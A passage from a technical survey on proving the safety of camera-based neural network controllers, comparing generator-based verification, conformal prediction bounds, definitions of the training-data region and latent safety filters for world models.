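The check can expose a bad generator. One candidate had learned to draw only the gaps between the centerline dashes, and its distances were clearly larger. The verifier could have completed a proof with that generator too, but the proof would have left out large parts of the runway markings.

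But the check covers only the generator's training images, which came from a 200-meter stretch of one simulated runway. Katz and colleagues also narrowed the range of the two extra numbers from between −1 and 1 to between −0.8 and 0.8, because the generator often produced flawed images near the edges. This removed 36% of the combinations from the proof. They found that it hardly affected recall, but they measured recall only on the training images.

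The controller in this proof updates its steering once a second. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, point out that more frequent updates usually improve control but shrink the area that earlier methods can prove safe, because each update adds approximation error to the verifier's calculation. They approximate the controller in each cell by a linear function with an allowance for error, which lets them analyze steering that updates continuously. They use the same generator, so their result has the same gap between generated and real images.

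### Allowing for the gap

In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) deal with the gap by assuming that, for every state and every real-world condition, the true image is within ε of some image the generator can produce for that state. If the verifier allows for every image within ε of a generated one, the states it finds reachable include every state the real system can reach. The proof is by induction over time steps.

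They do not try to verify every starting state. They draw N starting states at random, verify each one against all generated images, and count the number V that pass. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of all starting states that are safe for the chosen number of steps is at least

V/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)).

The guarantee is therefore probabilistic over starting states but covers the worst case for camera images. With 2,000 starting states and δ = 0.05, it can certify at most 97.0%, even if every state passes. The rule of three would give 99.85%, so the formula is needlessly conservative when no state fails.

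The assumption about images is much harder to satisfy than the sampling requirement. Ma and colleagues argue that it can be met with enough training data and a flexible enough generator. But no finite set of images can show that it holds, because it concerns the largest gap over all real images, including those nobody has taken.

Even the typical gap is large. Akinwande and colleagues measured the taxiing generator's error on new simulated frames at 0.041 per pixel, a distance of about 0.46 over 128 pixels. Their own generator for color images from the braking car has an error of 0.118 per pixel value, or about 6.5 over the whole image. The closest image a generator can produce may be nearer than this, but ε has to cover the worst case. A verifier that covers every change of that size must also cover changes that no camera makes but that would mislead the controller.

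In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) treat the vision network's output as the true state plus an error, which avoids defining a set of images. They use conformal prediction to bound the error from recorded runs, and a verifier combines this bound with the known equations of motion. The error is often larger in some states than in others, for example when speed blurs the image, so they divide the states into regions and calibrate a bound for each.

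Applying conformal prediction separately at each of 238 steps would take at least 23,799 recorded runs to keep the total risk below 1%, because the risk at each step would have to be below about 1 in 23,800. Using a single score for each whole run takes only 99 runs. Geng and colleagues' regional bounds gave much smaller sets of reachable states than an earlier method with bounds that vary over time. They tested the bounds on a simulated car that reads its position from images and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner.

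Their guarantee uses real observations and needs no generator. But it is only a coverage guarantee, so it does not rule out rare images that cause large errors.

### The definitions side by side

The table compares the rival definitions on the five requirements for a guarantee and includes the probabilist's support for reference. The last column lists the changes of encoding that don't affect which inputs count as inside.

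| Region S | Coverage | Uniform error bound | Run-time test | Staying inside | Encodings it survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convex hull | Almost none in high dimensions | Needs a limit on curvature | Exact, by linear program | Shrink the region by ε | Invertible affine maps |
| Manifold | None for a bare surface with noise, high for a wide tube | Needs a limit on slope and closely spaced examples | Distance to a learned surface, which may be in the wrong place | Only for a tube | Surface: smooth invertible maps. Tube: distance-preserving maps |
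| Density level set | Any chosen level | None | Fast, with a learned density | Lyapunov density model | Volume-preserving maps |
| Balls around training points | High only with large balls or very many examples | Needs a limit on slope | Nearest-neighbor search | Shrink the region by ε | Distance-preserving maps |
| Region relative to the functions | From none to all, depending on the class | Needs a class that contains the true function | Search for functions that disagree, usually infeasible for large networks | No general method | Any invertible map, if the functions change with it |
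| Probabilist's support | Complete | None | Impossible from samples alone | Certain only if it is the whole space | Continuous invertible maps with a continuous inverse |

The last column matters even when only the units change. The quadrotor's state mixes distances with angles in radians. Converting the angles to degrees multiplies the differences between them by about 57, which changes which states are within r of a training example, so a guarantee based on balls has to specify the units. The hull and a density level set with fixed coverage still contain the same states after the conversion.

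Every bound in the error column requires a limit on the function being learned, as defenders of the function-based view would expect.

### A combination for about a dozen dimensions

No row meets all five requirements, but a combination could. Balls around the training data are the best starting point because they have an error bound and a fast test, and are thick enough to shrink without vanishing. A function like Kang and colleagues' G, with distance in place of density, could keep a system inside the balls even if the system cannot correct itself in one step. Conformal calibration on whole runs could measure how often starting conditions or disturbances still push the system out, and a simple backup controller could take over when that happens.

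The number of dimensions limits this approach. If the data were arranged on a regular grid, the number of points along each side would show how thinly they are spread.

| Data | Dimensions | Examples | Grid points per side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-dimensional system | 4 | 9,000 | 9.7 |
| Car with a camera, described by state and obstacles | 8 | 250,000 | 4.7 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 9 million | 3.8 |
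| Runway images, described by pixels | 128 | 10,000 | 1.07 |

A billion examples would give ten points per side in 9 dimensions, or four per side in 15. So a guarantee that covers a whole box of states is realistic up to roughly a dozen dimensions, and only for functions that vary slowly enough to be estimated from a few points per side. The robot arm shows that a guarantee over a narrower region can work in more dimensions, as long as the system controls which states it visits, but no controller can do this for conditions such as lighting.

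The guarantee depends most on L, the limit on the slope. The distance to the data, the training error, and the share of runs that stay inside can all be checked, but an error in L might not show up in the training data. If the quadrotor's true L were twice the estimate, its guaranteed error could rise from 0.134 to as much as 0.27. The best source for L is physics. For the quadrotor, the equations for rotating a rigid body limit how quickly its motion can change with its tilt. But engineers who know the equations that well need a learned model less, so the guarantee is strongest in cases where learning adds little. It is most useful when physics limits the slope but does not give the function, as with friction or drag over a known range of speeds.

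The guarantees that model camera images depend on a second assumption as much as on L. They all replace the pixels with between 4 and about 15 numbers and assume that those numbers capture everything that matters in the image.

### Raw images in 2025 and 2026

Recent verification work uses larger images and better generators. On the color version of the braking benchmark, where each image has 3,072 pixel values, Akinwande and colleagues proved 4,677 of the 10,000 cells safe and found failures in 3,498. Nearly all of the remaining 1,825 were still unanalyzed. Their generator's extra inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting, so the proof covers a stated range of conditions rather than a range of numbers with no physical meaning.

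The proofs also take enough computation to affect an engineer's choice of network. The color result took 550 GPU-hours, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the full benchmark would take about 3,600. In about ten GPU-hours, they could verify only 10 cells with the most accurate distance network they tried, which had an average error of 0.17 meters, but 120 cells with a network whose error was 0.38 meters.

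*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) takes the opposite approach and generates exactly one image for each state. This removes the extra inputs and makes the sets of reachable states between 2 and 637 times smaller than with an older generator. Training also rewards images that lead the controller to the right action, which matters more for safety than matching every pixel. But with one image per state, S is only a surface, and any change in lighting moves the real camera's images off it. The paper leaves the transfer of its proofs to the real system for future work.

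Latent safety filters are designed to work directly with raw images. They compress each image into a latent state, a vector of learned features, and use a world model that predicts how this vector changes to score the safety of actions. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), the vector has 544 numbers. Calculating the safe set exactly is infeasible, since a grid with even two points per dimension would have about 10^164 points. The filters therefore learn an approximation, which lacks the safety proof of an exact calculation.

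A world model's errors can also make danger look safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a robot's world model that first predicted the robot would enter an unfamiliar failure region, then predicted it would jump straight to a safe state. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that feature collapse can give a safe state and an unsafe one the same latent vector. The filter then has to allow both or block both, however well it draws its boundary.

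*When World Models Lie* compares a world model's predictions with the camera images that follow, instead of testing in advance whether an input is familiar. In one test, a simulated car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. A score based on disagreement among several predictors stayed low throughout the zone, and the filters used for comparison failed to prevent a crash. The prediction errors rose as soon as the car entered the zone, and the paper's filter steered it away in time.

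The paper proves a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the margin the filter allows. The proof assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, which a new slippery zone would violate. The limit is also loose over short runs. With two tolerances of 5% each and an adaptation rate of 0.05, it allows the error to exceed the margin on about 43 of 238 steps (18%), and those steps could come just before a collision.

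None of these systems provides a uniform error bound for raw images from a real camera. Ma and colleagues come closest, because their theorem applies to the real system if every real image is within ε of a generated one. They tested their method on a physical one-tenth-scale car, using a generator adapted with 400 labeled photographs. The generator's images have 128 gray pixels, the same number as the runway images of 2021. Applying the proof to the car still requires assuming the hardest part of the guarantee, a uniform bound that covers images nobody has seen.
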